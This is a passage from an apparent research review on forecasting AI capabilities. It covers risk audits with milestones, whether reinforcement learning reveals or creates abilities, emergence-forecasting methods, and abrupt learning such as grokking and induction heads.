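The reason is easiest to see if all four milestones have the same success rate. Forty failures are compatible with a rate of up to 8.8%, since (1 − 0.088)^40 is about 0.025. An agent that always returns to the start needs four successes in a row, and the probability of that at an 8.8% rate is about 0.00006. In 169 attempts, such a run could begin at 166 different points, so the chance of at least one such run is at most 166 × 0.00006, or just under 1%.

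An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes, with any number of failures between them. At the same 8.8% success rate, it has a 0.8% chance of completing the task within ten attempts, a 1.2% chance within eleven, and a more than 99.9% chance within 169.

For a small step rate *p*, *k* milestones and a large number of attempts *B*, the risk is approximately *Bp*^*k* if a failure erases all progress and (*Bp*)^*k*/*k*! if progress is kept. Doubling the attempts on a task with four milestones therefore doubles the first risk and multiplies the second by 16. Which formula applies depends on the task. An intruder may lose all access after setting off an alarm, while someone writing a program can save each working part. In many real tasks, checkpoints preserve only some of the progress.

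The amount of evidence needed differs just as much. Suppose a developer wants to show that the risk is at most 0.01% over a million attempts at a task with four milestones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that this takes about 1,200 failed trials if failures erase all progress and 16 million if progress is kept. Testing the task as a whole would take far more trials. If failures erase progress, the success rate of a complete run must be roughly one in ten billion or lower, and showing that would take about 37 billion failed runs.

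The savings hold only if the agent's chance of passing the next milestone is never higher during deployment than the rate in the audit, whatever has happened before. The audit does not test this assumption. The calculation also assumes that the agent cannot skip a milestone or find another route, but Højmark and colleagues found that agents often reach correct answers outside the prescribed path.

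A shared cause can make the assumption false even if the average rates are right. Suppose the agent passes every milestone with the prompts that 8.8% of users write, and none with anyone else's. In an audit that draws a new prompt for every trial, each milestone has a success rate of 8.8%, and forty failures are unlikely but possible. But a single user has an 8.8% chance of completing all four milestones in the first four attempts, far above the certified 1%. The assumption would also be false if the agent learned from its failures, because its later attempts would succeed more often than the trials in the audit.

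## Whether reinforcement learning reveals abilities or creates them

Reinforcement learning can turn a model that nearly always fails at a kind of problem into one that usually solves it. Researchers disagree about where the new successes come from. Some think the base model could already write the solutions and training only makes them more frequent. Others think training can also combine existing skills into solutions the base model would practically never have written. If the first group is right, forecasting is fairly easy, because taking enough samples from the base model would show what training could achieve.

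### What a reward can reinforce

Most of the experiments in this debate use a training method called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, a checker gives each answer a reward *r* of 1 or 0, and the method converts the rewards into "advantages":

*A* = (*r* − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the rewards on that problem, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

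This is a good reason to expect that training mostly amplifies what the model already writes. But the model uses the same weights for every problem, so rewards on one problem also change its answers to others. Training on easier problems may therefore enable the model to solve a problem that never yielded a reward. The dispute is largely about how much training on some problems helps with others.

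### The case for revealing

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Their mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B, on six benchmarks ranging from school problems to competition questions. The trained models did better with one sample per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of samples. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points with 128 samples per problem.

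They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested saved copies along the way.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

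The model became much more reliable on the training problems, but the number it could solve at all fell slightly. Less varied answers explain only part of this drop. When Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of a trained model until its output was as varied as the base model's, it still did worse than the base model at large *k*. The drop is not inevitable, though. Of the six training algorithms they compared, three scored the same as the base model or marginally higher at pass@256 on new problems, but none was clearly better.

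An average could hide newly solved problems if the trained model failed on others that the base model had solved, so the individual problems matter too. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, all but one of which the base model had also solved.

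Some of the base model's correct answers could have been lucky guesses. To check, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model solved 25 such problems in the school mathematics set GSM8K, and for 24 of them at least one answer had correct reasoning. On AIME, after they removed the problems that were easiest to guess, the same was true of five out of six problems, with a seventh too unclear to judge. These samples are small, but they make guessing an unlikely explanation for most of the base model's lead. The curves also crossed in programming, where guessing is even less likely.

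Their other argument, from perplexity, is weaker. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. On two AIME problems, the trained model's answers had about the same perplexity under the base model as the likelier of the base model's own answers. But an average over a long answer can hide a single improbable, decisive step. A token with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token answer by only about 1.4%.

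Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning keeps a model within the limits of its base model, while distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written reasoning, can take it beyond those limits. They leave open whether the result would change if reinforcement learning ran much longer or had the model act over many turns.

### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

If training changes only a few decisions, researchers should be able to find them. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran a base model, Qwen3-4B, side by side with its trained version and compared the two models' most probable choices at each token. They used the trained model's token where the choices differed and otherwise sampled from the base model.

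On 120 AIME problems, the base model scored 10.0% with one attempt and the trained model scored 19.3%. The mixture took only about 4% of its tokens from the trained model but scored 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds that the ability was already in the base model, because 4% of these answers is a lot of help. They averaged about 6,200 tokens, so the trained model supplied roughly 250 tokens per answer, each chosen based on the problem and the work so far. A student whom an expert corrected 250 times during an exam would have had substantial help. The result shows that the base model can write most of a solution once something else makes certain choices for it, but not that it could make those choices itself.

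A much smaller intervention is better evidence of a latent ability. The trained model nearly always began its answers with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin with that word raised its score to 13.2%, which accounted for 35% of the gain. The word is the same for every problem and contains no mathematics, so this part of the gain must have come from the existing weights. The later replacements added another 5.2 points, and most of that increase depended on which token the trained model chose. When Zhang, Lu and colleagues instead inserted the base model's own most probable token at the points of disagreement, the score rose by less than a third as much. Simple rules for inserting words such as "Wait", which the trained model used often, made the base model worse.

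They also tested whether training merely sharpens the base model's distribution, making its most likely answers even more likely. Their sampler aimed to draw answers in proportion to the fourth power of their original probability, so that an answer twice as probable as another would become 16 times as probable. This recovered 18% of training's gain on MATH-500, an easier benchmark, but did not consistently improve results on AIME. A version they ran on all 120 problems scored 9.8%, slightly below ordinary sampling. The sampler left more long answers unfinished, which may partly explain the poor results.

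The failure of sharpening doesn't refute Yue and colleagues, because sharpening favours whatever is probable under the base model, right or wrong, while a reward favours right answers even if they are rare. The trained model's lead also vanished with enough samples, as Yue and colleagues would expect. At *k* = 256 it solved 61.4% of the problems and the base model solved 61.6%. The mixture solved 67.5%, clearly more than the trained model, but the 95% interval for its lead over the base model just includes zero.

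### Learning to combine known functions

On school mathematics and common programming tasks, the base models had probably seen similar problems in pre-training and could already solve most of them given many samples. That leaves little room for reinforcement learning to create new abilities. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed a task to avoid this problem.

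One experiment used 25 functions that transform strings of letters, each with a meaningless name. "func_16", for example, removes repeated adjacent letters. Llama 3.1 8B first learned what each function does through fine-tuning on correct worked answers. It was then trained on nested problems, such as finding the output of func_2(func_16(x)), using reinforcement learning with a reward for the correct final string. The test used functions that had not appeared in the nested training problems.

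Reinforcement learning on two-function problems raised the success rate on three-function problems from 5% to about 30%, and on four-function problems from 1% to 15%. Reinforcement learning on single functions barely improved the success rate on problems with three or more. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers to the two-function problems never raised the three-function success rate above 2.6%.

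On five-function problems, the trained model's lead over the base model also grew with more samples, from 4 points with one sample to about 25 points with 1,024. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite pattern. On problems with one or two functions, the gap narrowed as the number of samples grew. If training had only made the base model's rare solutions more common, the lead on five-function problems should have shrunk too.

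The new skill also carried over to a different task. In Countdown, a player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. A model that had learned basic Countdown skills solved 17% of problems with three numbers. It solved 35% after reinforcement learning on nested string functions alone. A model with the same string training but no Countdown skills failed completely.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve problems that it practically could not solve before. It is less clear that the model started with no ability to compose functions. It could already solve a few of the nested problems, and its pre-training surely included code with nested function calls. Before the reinforcement learning, more than half of its failures on three-function problems came from ignoring the nesting. The earlier fine-tuning had used only single functions, so it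 may have taught the model to ignore nesting, a habit that reinforcement learning then removed. A prompt that told the model to work outwards from the innermost function would have helped test this.

### Whether composition can start from nothing

Several other experiments partly support Yuan and colleagues. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports that reinforcement learning enabled a small model, which had already learned to rewrite strings of symbols one step at a time, to solve problems that it had rarely solved before, even with far more samples. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that a one-billion-parameter Llama model scored 36.9% on unfamiliar combinations of skills when it first learned the skills separately and then practiced combining them through reinforcement learning, compared with 10.5% when it was fine-tuned directly on combinations.

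Training a model on separate skills usually doesn't teach it to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models became good at individual mathematical skills but still almost always failed when a problem needed two together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on separate skills does little for whole tasks, although practice on whole tasks also improves the separate skills.

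*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports an exception. A model trained on separate skills for simulating bouncing objects, such as a moving box or a rotating one, went from near zero to 60–70% on combinations it had not seen, but stayed near zero on problems with a qualitatively new kind of motion. Combining these skills may mostly mean putting two familiar pieces of code into one program, which is easier than passing a result correctly through a chain of functions.

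Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman report the clearest contrary result in *Select and Improve* (2026). They taught a small Qwen model arithmetic in which arbitrary symbols stood for the numbers 0 to 10. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of several operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The model learned to work forwards, backwards, or both ways. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine steps.

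| Methods learned beforehand | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model that knew both methods improved most because it learned which one suited each kind of problem. The other two never acquired the method they lacked, but the model that could only work backwards became much better at doing so, going from 38.9% to 96.0% on problems that asked for the starting number.

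Krishnamurthy and colleagues then chained several problems together, so that the answer to one became an input to the next. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five problems when the model had already seen worked examples of two-problem chains. Without such examples, it produced no improvement, even though the model could solve the individual problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

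The two results may be compatible. Yuan and colleagues rewarded the model on two-function problems, some of which it could already solve. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of three to five parts. If the model never completed one, every advantage was zero, so it had nothing to learn from.

A few worked solutions can be enough for a model to start earning rewards. Cai and colleagues sampled each training problem up to 256 times to find which ones a model could barely solve and which it couldn't solve at all. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems from around that boundary, then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

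This shows that a training process can take a model beyond what 256 samples of the base model reveal, but not all of the gain can be attributed to reinforcement learning, because the stronger model's solutions provided new information. Those solutions also demonstrated general habits, such as trying several approaches and checking the work, so some of the gain may have come from latent abilities that a better prompt might have brought out of the base model.

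### Training at the edge of competence

Researchers rarely know exactly what a language model saw in pre-training, which makes it hard to say what reinforcement learning added. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, removed this uncertainty by training small models of 100 million parameters from scratch on artificial word problems. They measured each problem's difficulty by its number of arithmetic operations, and counted an answer as correct only if every intermediate step was right.

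The researchers pre-trained the model on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning to problems of different lengths. On lengths covered in pre-training, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but never pass@128, which matches Yue and colleagues' findings. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points on problems longer than any in pre-training. The gains extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had scored near zero. Training directly on very long problems worked much less well because the model solved too few of them to earn enough rewards.

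Zhang, Neubig and Yue call the productive range the "edge of competence". This range explains much of the disagreement, because Yue and colleagues mostly tested problems that their base models could already solve with many samples, while Yuan and colleagues tested harder problems but trained on ones just within the model's ability.

A second experiment varied how much of the pre-training data came from one setting for the word problems, such as a school instead of a zoo. The data included only that setting's simplest problems, which took two operations. When these made up 0.1% of the data or less, reinforcement learning could not extend the model's skills to that setting. At 1% it could, even for problems with 20 operations. One per cent of 10 billion tokens is still 100 million, so the model had seen many simple examples. But a developer who searched the pre-training data only for complete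 solutions to long problems in that setting would have found none.

### Measuring solutions and steps separately

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that whether reinforcement learning creates abilities depends on what the base model can already do. Qu proposes measuring the base model's full-solution support and primitive coverage before training. Full-solution support is the chance that the model produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of samples, and primitive coverage is how reliably it performs each separate step.

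| Full-solution support | Primitive coverage | Qu's name for the case | Expected effect of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Amplification | Existing solutions become frequent, with most of the gain at small *k* |
| Low | High | Composition-limited | Large gains if some complete solutions earn rewards; otherwise the model first needs worked compositions, easier problems or rewards for partial progress |
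| Low | Low | Acquisition-limited | Probably little until other training supplies the missing steps |
| High | Low | Diagnostic mismatch | Unclear, because the measurements conflict |

A model that solves a task must be able to do every necessary step, so if it fails a test of one of those steps, something is wrong with the test. The model may be using a different method, repeating a memorised answer or exploiting a shortcut, or the step tests may be badly designed. Qu advises reading the successful answers to find out which.

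To measure support, a tester uses pass@*k* at the largest affordable *k* and reads some of the successes to check for lucky guesses. Measuring coverage requires a correct reference solution from a person, a stronger model or a program, which the tester splits into steps and tests one at a time. Coverage is the lowest success rate among the steps:

*c*(*x*) = min *q*ⱼ(*x*)

where *q*ⱼ(*x*) is the success rate on step *j* of problem *x*.

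Taking the minimum makes sense when one missing step blocks the whole solution, but it ignores the number of steps. A model that gets every step right 90% of the time has a coverage of 0.9 whether the task has two steps or twenty. By the product rule, it would complete the two-step task 81% of the time and the twenty-step task 12% of the time. Small errors accumulating over a longer task might therefore be mistaken for a failure of composition.

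Qu's third instrument is the handoff curve. The tester supplies the first *t* steps of a correct solution and measures *H*(*t*), how often the model completes the rest. Qu measures the composition gap as the difference from unaided success, *H*(*t*) − *H*(0). If a model solves nothing unaided but usually finishes once it has the first step, it probably struggles to find that step.

A gap can also appear because a model that starts partway through a task has less work left. Suppose a model chooses every step of a ten-step task correctly but carries out each one with 80% reliability. It completes the task 11% of the time unaided and 33% of the time if it starts halfway. This 22-point gap involves no failure of composition. Testers should therefore compare the handoff curve with the curve calculated from the success rates of the individual steps.

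### Three small models and two operations

Qu tested the two main measurements on Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The task had two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F to 48213 gives 82134, and applying G to that gives 12134. Each test problem was a sequence of two to four operations that included both F and G, and a program checked every intermediate string.

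Qu fine-tuned copies of each model in six ways. Some copies learned only F, some learned both operations separately, and some then also trained on 100 or 300 worked examples of mixed sequences. Qu tested every copy on 150 new problems, with 64 samples per problem, then applied the same reinforcement learning to all copies. The scores after reinforcement learning are averages of three runs.

| Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning | Qwen3: pass@64 before | Qwen3: pass@1 before → after | Gemma: pass@64 before | Gemma: pass@1 before → after | Qwen2.5: pass@64 before | Qwen2.5: pass@1 before → after |
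|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 mixed sequences | 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 mixed sequences | 3.3% | 0.3% → 17.2% | 2.0% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 9.3% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G | 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 mixed sequences | 18.0% | 6.4% → 45.2% | 63.3% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 7.3% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
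| F and G, then 300 mixed sequences | 89.3% | 75.1% → 98.8% | 98.7% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 53.3% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

The three copies that had learned F and G separately carried out each operation almost perfectly, but none solved a single test problem in 64 samples. They were identical by Qu's two measurements, yet reinforcement learning raised Gemma's score to 47.6% and did not improve the two Qwen models.

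Qu found a likely reason in Gemma's training logs. Before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 samples, so training had a few successes to reward. The 150 test problems were too few to show this reliably, because at the same 0.3% rate there was a 64% chance that Gemma could solve none of them. The explanation would be more convincing if Qu gave the same count for the two Qwen models. Luck may also have played a part. If Gemma had solved each of the six problems only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000 samples, and a training run of 21,000 samples would have more than a one-in-three chance of finding no success.

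The step tests were wrong in a different way about the copies that had learned F and then trained on 300 mixed sequences. When Qu asked these copies to carry out G by itself, they succeeded at most 1% of the time, so a tester would have wrongly concluded that they lacked the skill. But they used G correctly inside some complete solutions, and reinforcement learning raised their scores to between 17% and 40%. They failed the test because they had seen G only inside longer sequences, so being asked for G by itself was unfamiliar.

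### What the base model can and cannot predict

Across the 18 copies, full-solution support predicted improvement better than primitive coverage did. All nine copies that had solved at least one test problem before reinforcement learning improved with it, while only one of the nine that had solved none improved. Seven of the nine copies with high coverage improved, but so did three of the nine with low coverage. Qu accepts that the experiment doesn't show that coverage improves a prediction based on support.

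The table does suggest another use for coverage, which is to predict which models a small amount of further teaching would help. Before training on any mixed sequences, the copies that could do only F and those that could do both operations all had zero support. After 100 mixed sequences, the copies that could do only F still solved nothing, while those that could do both solved between 7% and 63% of the problems within 64 samples. An evaluator who finds high coverage and no complete solutions could fine-tune a copy of the model on a few worked compositions and test it again. If the copy starts to succeed, reinforcement learning could probably improve it much further.

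Even support is a weak predictor of how large the improvement will be. Before reinforcement learning, two of the Qwen2.5 copies had similar pass@64 scores, 7.3% and 9.3%. Afterwards they scored 31.1% and 39.9% with a single attempt, and the copy that did better had failed the test of G. Reinforcement learning can also raise a model's single-attempt score above the base model's score at large *k*. The Qwen3 copy with 100 mixed sequences solved 18.0% of the problems with 64 attempts before reinforcement learning, and 45.2% with one attempt afterwards.

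The evaluator's choice of problems also matters. A model may never solve the dangerous task but sometimes solve easier tasks of the same kind, and rewarding it for those can improve its performance on the harder one. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, training on problems with two functions improved results on problems with five, and in Zhang, Neubig and Yue's, training on 11 to 14 operations improved results on up to 20. An evaluator who measured support only on the final task would have missed both routes. Evaluators should sample related tasks of increasing difficulty, including, if they can get them, the problems that the developer plans to use in training.

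If a model never succeeds anywhere on the ladder and also fails the separate steps, that is better evidence that reinforcement learning alone won't produce the ability soon. This evidence is still weaker than it looks, because the isolated test of G was so misleading. It also doesn't apply to training that includes worked solutions from elsewhere.

### From small models to frontier training

The best evidence that reinforcement learning creates new solutions comes from experiments on artificial tasks with models of 100 million to 8 billion parameters. These tasks have known steps, usually one natural way to divide a solution, and a program that can check every answer. Few real tasks have all these properties. A cyberattack, for example, can succeed in many ways. Yue and colleagues' evidence is closer to practice because it comes from ordinary mathematics and programming and from models of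 up to 32 billion parameters. But the base models could already solve most of their problems when sampled many times, and both sides expect reinforcement learning to amplify existing abilities on such problems.

GRPO needs some successful attempts to reward, and this should also hold for large models because it follows from how GRPO calculates advantages. The same requirement applies to any model that learns only from a final pass or fail. Developers can get around it by rewarding intermediate progress, starting with easier problems or adding worked solutions, so it limits one training method more than it limits what developers can achieve.

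Whether 64 samples, 300 worked examples or 1% of the pre-training data is enough depends on the model, the task and the amount of training, so these particular numbers should not carry over to other cases. Small success rates matter more in larger training runs. If a run includes 10 million attempts at a type of problem and the model succeeds once in a million, there will be about ten successes to reward, although a test with 64 samples would almost certainly show none.

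Larger base models probably also know more of the necessary steps and solve more hard problems at least occasionally, which would put more tasks at the edge of their competence. This is a reason to expect reinforcement learning to achieve more with them than with the small models in these experiments, though none of the experiments tests this directly.

Repeated training makes long-range forecasts even harder. Cai and colleagues sampled the model again after each round because it could now earn rewards on problems it had not been able to solve before. A measurement on the base model may predict the first round reasonably well, but the second round starts from a different model, which can solve problems the base model never did.

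## New training data and abilities that form abruptly in training

A pass-or-fail reward gives a model little information beyond which of its own attempts worked. If the model lacks facts or steps that a task needs, they usually have to come from new documents or another model's answers. A developer knows which data it plans to add, so it can partly foresee what the next model will learn. The timing is harder to foresee, because an ability can appear within a small fraction of a training run.

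### Where the missing information comes from

In further pre-training, a model learns from documents. These may be new, or the model may have already trained on similar ones without learning everything in them. A model can learn something about a subject from small fragments. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that OpenAI's early model GPT-2 was trained on English documents containing occasional bits of French, and that users could get basic French out of it. So even if no training document was mainly about a subject, a developer can't conclude that the model knows nothing about it.

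Many developers train models on specialised data before reinforcement learning, a stage called mid-training or annealing. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on 500 billion tokens of general text and then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of instructional and subject-specific material. The new information in this stage comes from the people who wrote and chose the documents. The stage can determine what reinforcement learning later achieves, because the model learns steps that reinforcement learning can reward.

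In distillation, a weaker model (the student) learns from the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher), so the information comes from the teacher's training. Sampling the student beforehand can't show what the teacher will add. What the student learns depends mostly on the teacher's outputs. Rathi and Radford cite an experiment in which the teacher had undergone "unlearning", training meant to remove an ability. A student distilled from scratch from this teacher performed like a model trained only on harmless data. Fine-tuning usually reverses unlearning quickly, so the teacher's weights probably still held the ability, but the student did not acquire it.

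Reading the teacher's outputs is still an imperfect check on what the student will learn. Barez and colleagues describe "subliminal learning", in which a student picks up a teacher's hidden bias from data that seem unrelated to it, such as sequences of numbers. Transferring a complex skill this way would probably require much more information than transferring a bias.

### Forecasting the next model by fine-tuning the present one

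Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) made the main attempt to predict abilities that current models lack, in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They started with a task on which no available model does better than chance, and tried to work out how good a model must be to beat chance.

They measure how good a model is by its pre-training loss, *L*. As the loss falls, accuracy on the task stays flat until the loss reaches some value *E*, the point of emergence, and then climbs:

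accuracy = *B* + *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0)

Here *B* is the accuracy before emergence and *A* is the slope of the climb. Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on the task moves *E* to a higher loss, so that weaker models begin to succeed, and that more examples move it further. They describe the shift with an "emergence law":

*E*(*D*) = *k*(log *D*)^α + *C*

*D* is the number of fine-tuning examples, and *k*, α and *C* are constants fitted to the results. The forecast for what happens without fine-tuning uses the small number of worked examples in an ordinary prompt as *D*.

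Suppose that *k* = 0.07, α = 1 and *C* = 1.6, with natural logarithms. The law then predicts that models fine-tuned on 8,000 examples start to improve at a loss of 2.23, those fine-tuned on 1,000 examples at 2.08, and those given five examples in a prompt at 1.71. If the best current model has a loss of 1.9, its successors must lower the loss by about 0.2 before they start to succeed with five-example prompts.

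Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, using copies saved during training. They fitted the law to the smallest model, which performed at or near chance on all four tasks, and checked it against the two larger ones. All four forecasts came within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss) of the true point, which was the criterion for success. They then discarded the later copies of the small model to see how early the forecast would have worked.

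| Task | Furthest successful forecast (multiple of the training compute used for the fit) |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 |
| CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 |

Attempts to forecast from still weaker models failed. On GSM8K, one forecast narrowly failed even though the forecasts on either side of it succeeded. A developer that uses ten times as much compute for each new model would be outside the method's range on every task. Snell and colleagues contrast their results with OpenAI's forecasts from a thousandth of the compute, which covered tasks where the smaller models already had some success. Snell's team chose four tasks that larger models were known to have learned, so the results can't show how often the method would predict an ability that never appears.

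They made one forecast nearer the frontier of the time. On APPS, a set of hard programming problems, Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved 0.04% to 0.16% of the problems. The law predicted emergence at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest open LLaMA 2 model had 70 billion, so they could not check the forecast. The success criterion was also generous, because the gap between 70 and 325 billion parameters was only about 0.15 nats. A forecast could be wrong by 0.1 nats and miss the necessary size by a wide margin.

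Unlike ordinary fine-tuning tests, this method doesn't require a tester to decide whether the examples taught an ability or revealed it, because it uses only the trend as the number of examples shrinks. Snell and colleagues leave open why the shift occurs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites evidence that fine-tuning mainly strengthens mechanisms a model already has, which would mean the shift comes partly from revealing existing abilities. The method can't be used if no practical amount of fine-tuning lifts the current models above chance, because there is then no trend to extrapolate. Snell and colleagues also expect it to be weaker for agents that must combine many skills, and perhaps for distilled models.

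### Later tests and a rival method

Loss becomes a less reliable guide to a model's abilities when the training data change. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models with the same pre-training loss have the same abilities across different sizes and architectures, as long as the pre-training data stay the same. Consistent with this, Snell and colleagues found that a second OpenLLaMA series, trained on different data, began to succeed at MMLU at a higher loss than the first, even when they measured the loss of both on the same outside text. They did predict which series would improve first, but only after fine-tuning models from each. An emergence law fitted to today's models is therefore of little use for predicting the abilities of a successor whose developer has added a large collection of, say, security research to the training data.

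van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, also make a task easier until weak models succeed, but they do it with hints instead of fine-tuning. In one version, the prompt includes the first part of a worked solution, much as in Qu's handoff curve. In another it includes the whole solution with some of the words hidden. A third version mixes the model's token probabilities with those of a stronger teacher. Leaving out adjustments for a floor and a ceiling, they fit

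accuracy = σ(β₁*C* + β₂*H* + β₃)

where *C* is the logarithm of training compute, *H* is the amount of help and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. In this formula, extra help has the same effect as extra compute. Setting *H* to zero gives the forecast for an unaided model.

Van Adrichem and colleagues used models trained with at most 10^20 operations to forecast the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10^23. Their forecast was within 3 percentage points of the true score of 25.9%, while an ordinary scaling law fitted to the same small models missed by 13 points. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

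A thousandfold range is a large improvement on a fourfold one, but it comes from one carefully matched series of models on one benchmark, with a teacher that could see the solution. The main comparisons also exclude cases where every model scored zero without hints, so, like Snell and colleagues' test, they provide little evidence about false alarms.

Any such method needs a person or model that can already solve the task. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) used models of at most a billion parameters to predict the reasoning scores of larger ones, by measuring the probability that the small models assigned to reasoning written by frontier models. This suits a developer that is catching up, but one at the frontier would need solutions written by people, which may not exist for a new kind of attack.

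### Delayed generalisation on modular arithmetic

The clearest example of abrupt learning within a single training run comes from small networks trained on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock (9 + 5 = 3 if the cycle has 11 numbers). Researchers trained a network on part of the addition table and tested it on the rest. They reported in 2022 that accuracy on the training sums became perfect early, while accuracy on the unseen sums stayed near chance for a long time and then rose sharply. They named this delayed generalisation "grokking".

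Barez and colleagues describe how researchers in 2023 analysed a trained network and found that it added numbers using trigonometric identities, in effect by adding angles. The researchers then measured this mechanism in copies saved earlier in training. It had grown gradually while the test score was flat and the network still relied on memorised answers. The score jumped once the general mechanism was complete and training had removed the memorised answers.

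A later explanation is that weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, eventually causes the general mechanism to replace the other one. The general mechanism is favored because it produces the same answers with smaller weights. Researchers then observed new effects that this explanation had predicted, including networks that lose the general solution again.

During the long flat period, a tester can see two saved copies of a network both fail every unseen problem, even though one has most of the mechanism and the other has none. Barez and colleagues caution that grokking occurs almost exclusively in narrow tasks where the network sees the same examples many times, and that the numbers don't apply to the pre-training of large language models.

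### Whether internal measures can give a warning

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested whether a progress measure could give a warning before an ability appeared. The ability was induction, which means continuing a repeated sequence: after "A B C A B", the model predicts C. Earlier work had shown that a simpler component forms first, an attention head that looks back at the previous token. (Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that select which earlier tokens to use.)

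Howe trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in their random seeds. The previous-token head appeared a median of 975 steps before induction did, about 15% of the run, and its timing predicted almost perfectly which models would acquire induction first. The training loss ranked the models equally well, but only 50 steps in advance. Howe then applied the prediction rule, unchanged, to new runs. The predicted interval contained the actual time induction appeared in all 10 runs of a wider model and in 9 of 10 runs on a different artificial language.

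Other changes to training would have broken the rule that induction follows the warning signal by a fixed number of steps. Halving the learning rate or the batch size made the gap about 2.3 times as long. Howe replaced the fixed gap with a ratio, in which induction arrives at about 1.19 times the step at which the warning signal appears. The ratio held in five further runs.

False alarms were a more serious problem. In a language designed to make looking at the previous token useful in itself, the head also formed in all ten runs where induction could not develop. Requiring both the head and an early improvement in copying eliminated these false alarms.

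All this depended on knowing in advance which ability to expect and what precedes it. Howe also tried a statistical measure of a network's internals that didn't require this knowledge. In the grokking experiments, it seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but in a confirmation test it raised false alarms, and it had mostly been detecting Howe's own changes to the training. Zhao lists finding progress measures automatically as an open problem. As Howe acknowledges, nobody knows the precursors of most dangerous abilities, so developers can't yet watch for those abilities by tracking precursors.

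Abilities also appear to form abruptly in ordinary language models. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds at each size. Simple abilities, such as repeating a sequence or working out which of two named people a sentence refers to, appeared suddenly and at different times in different runs. Larger models acquired them earlier on average, and some of the smallest never did.

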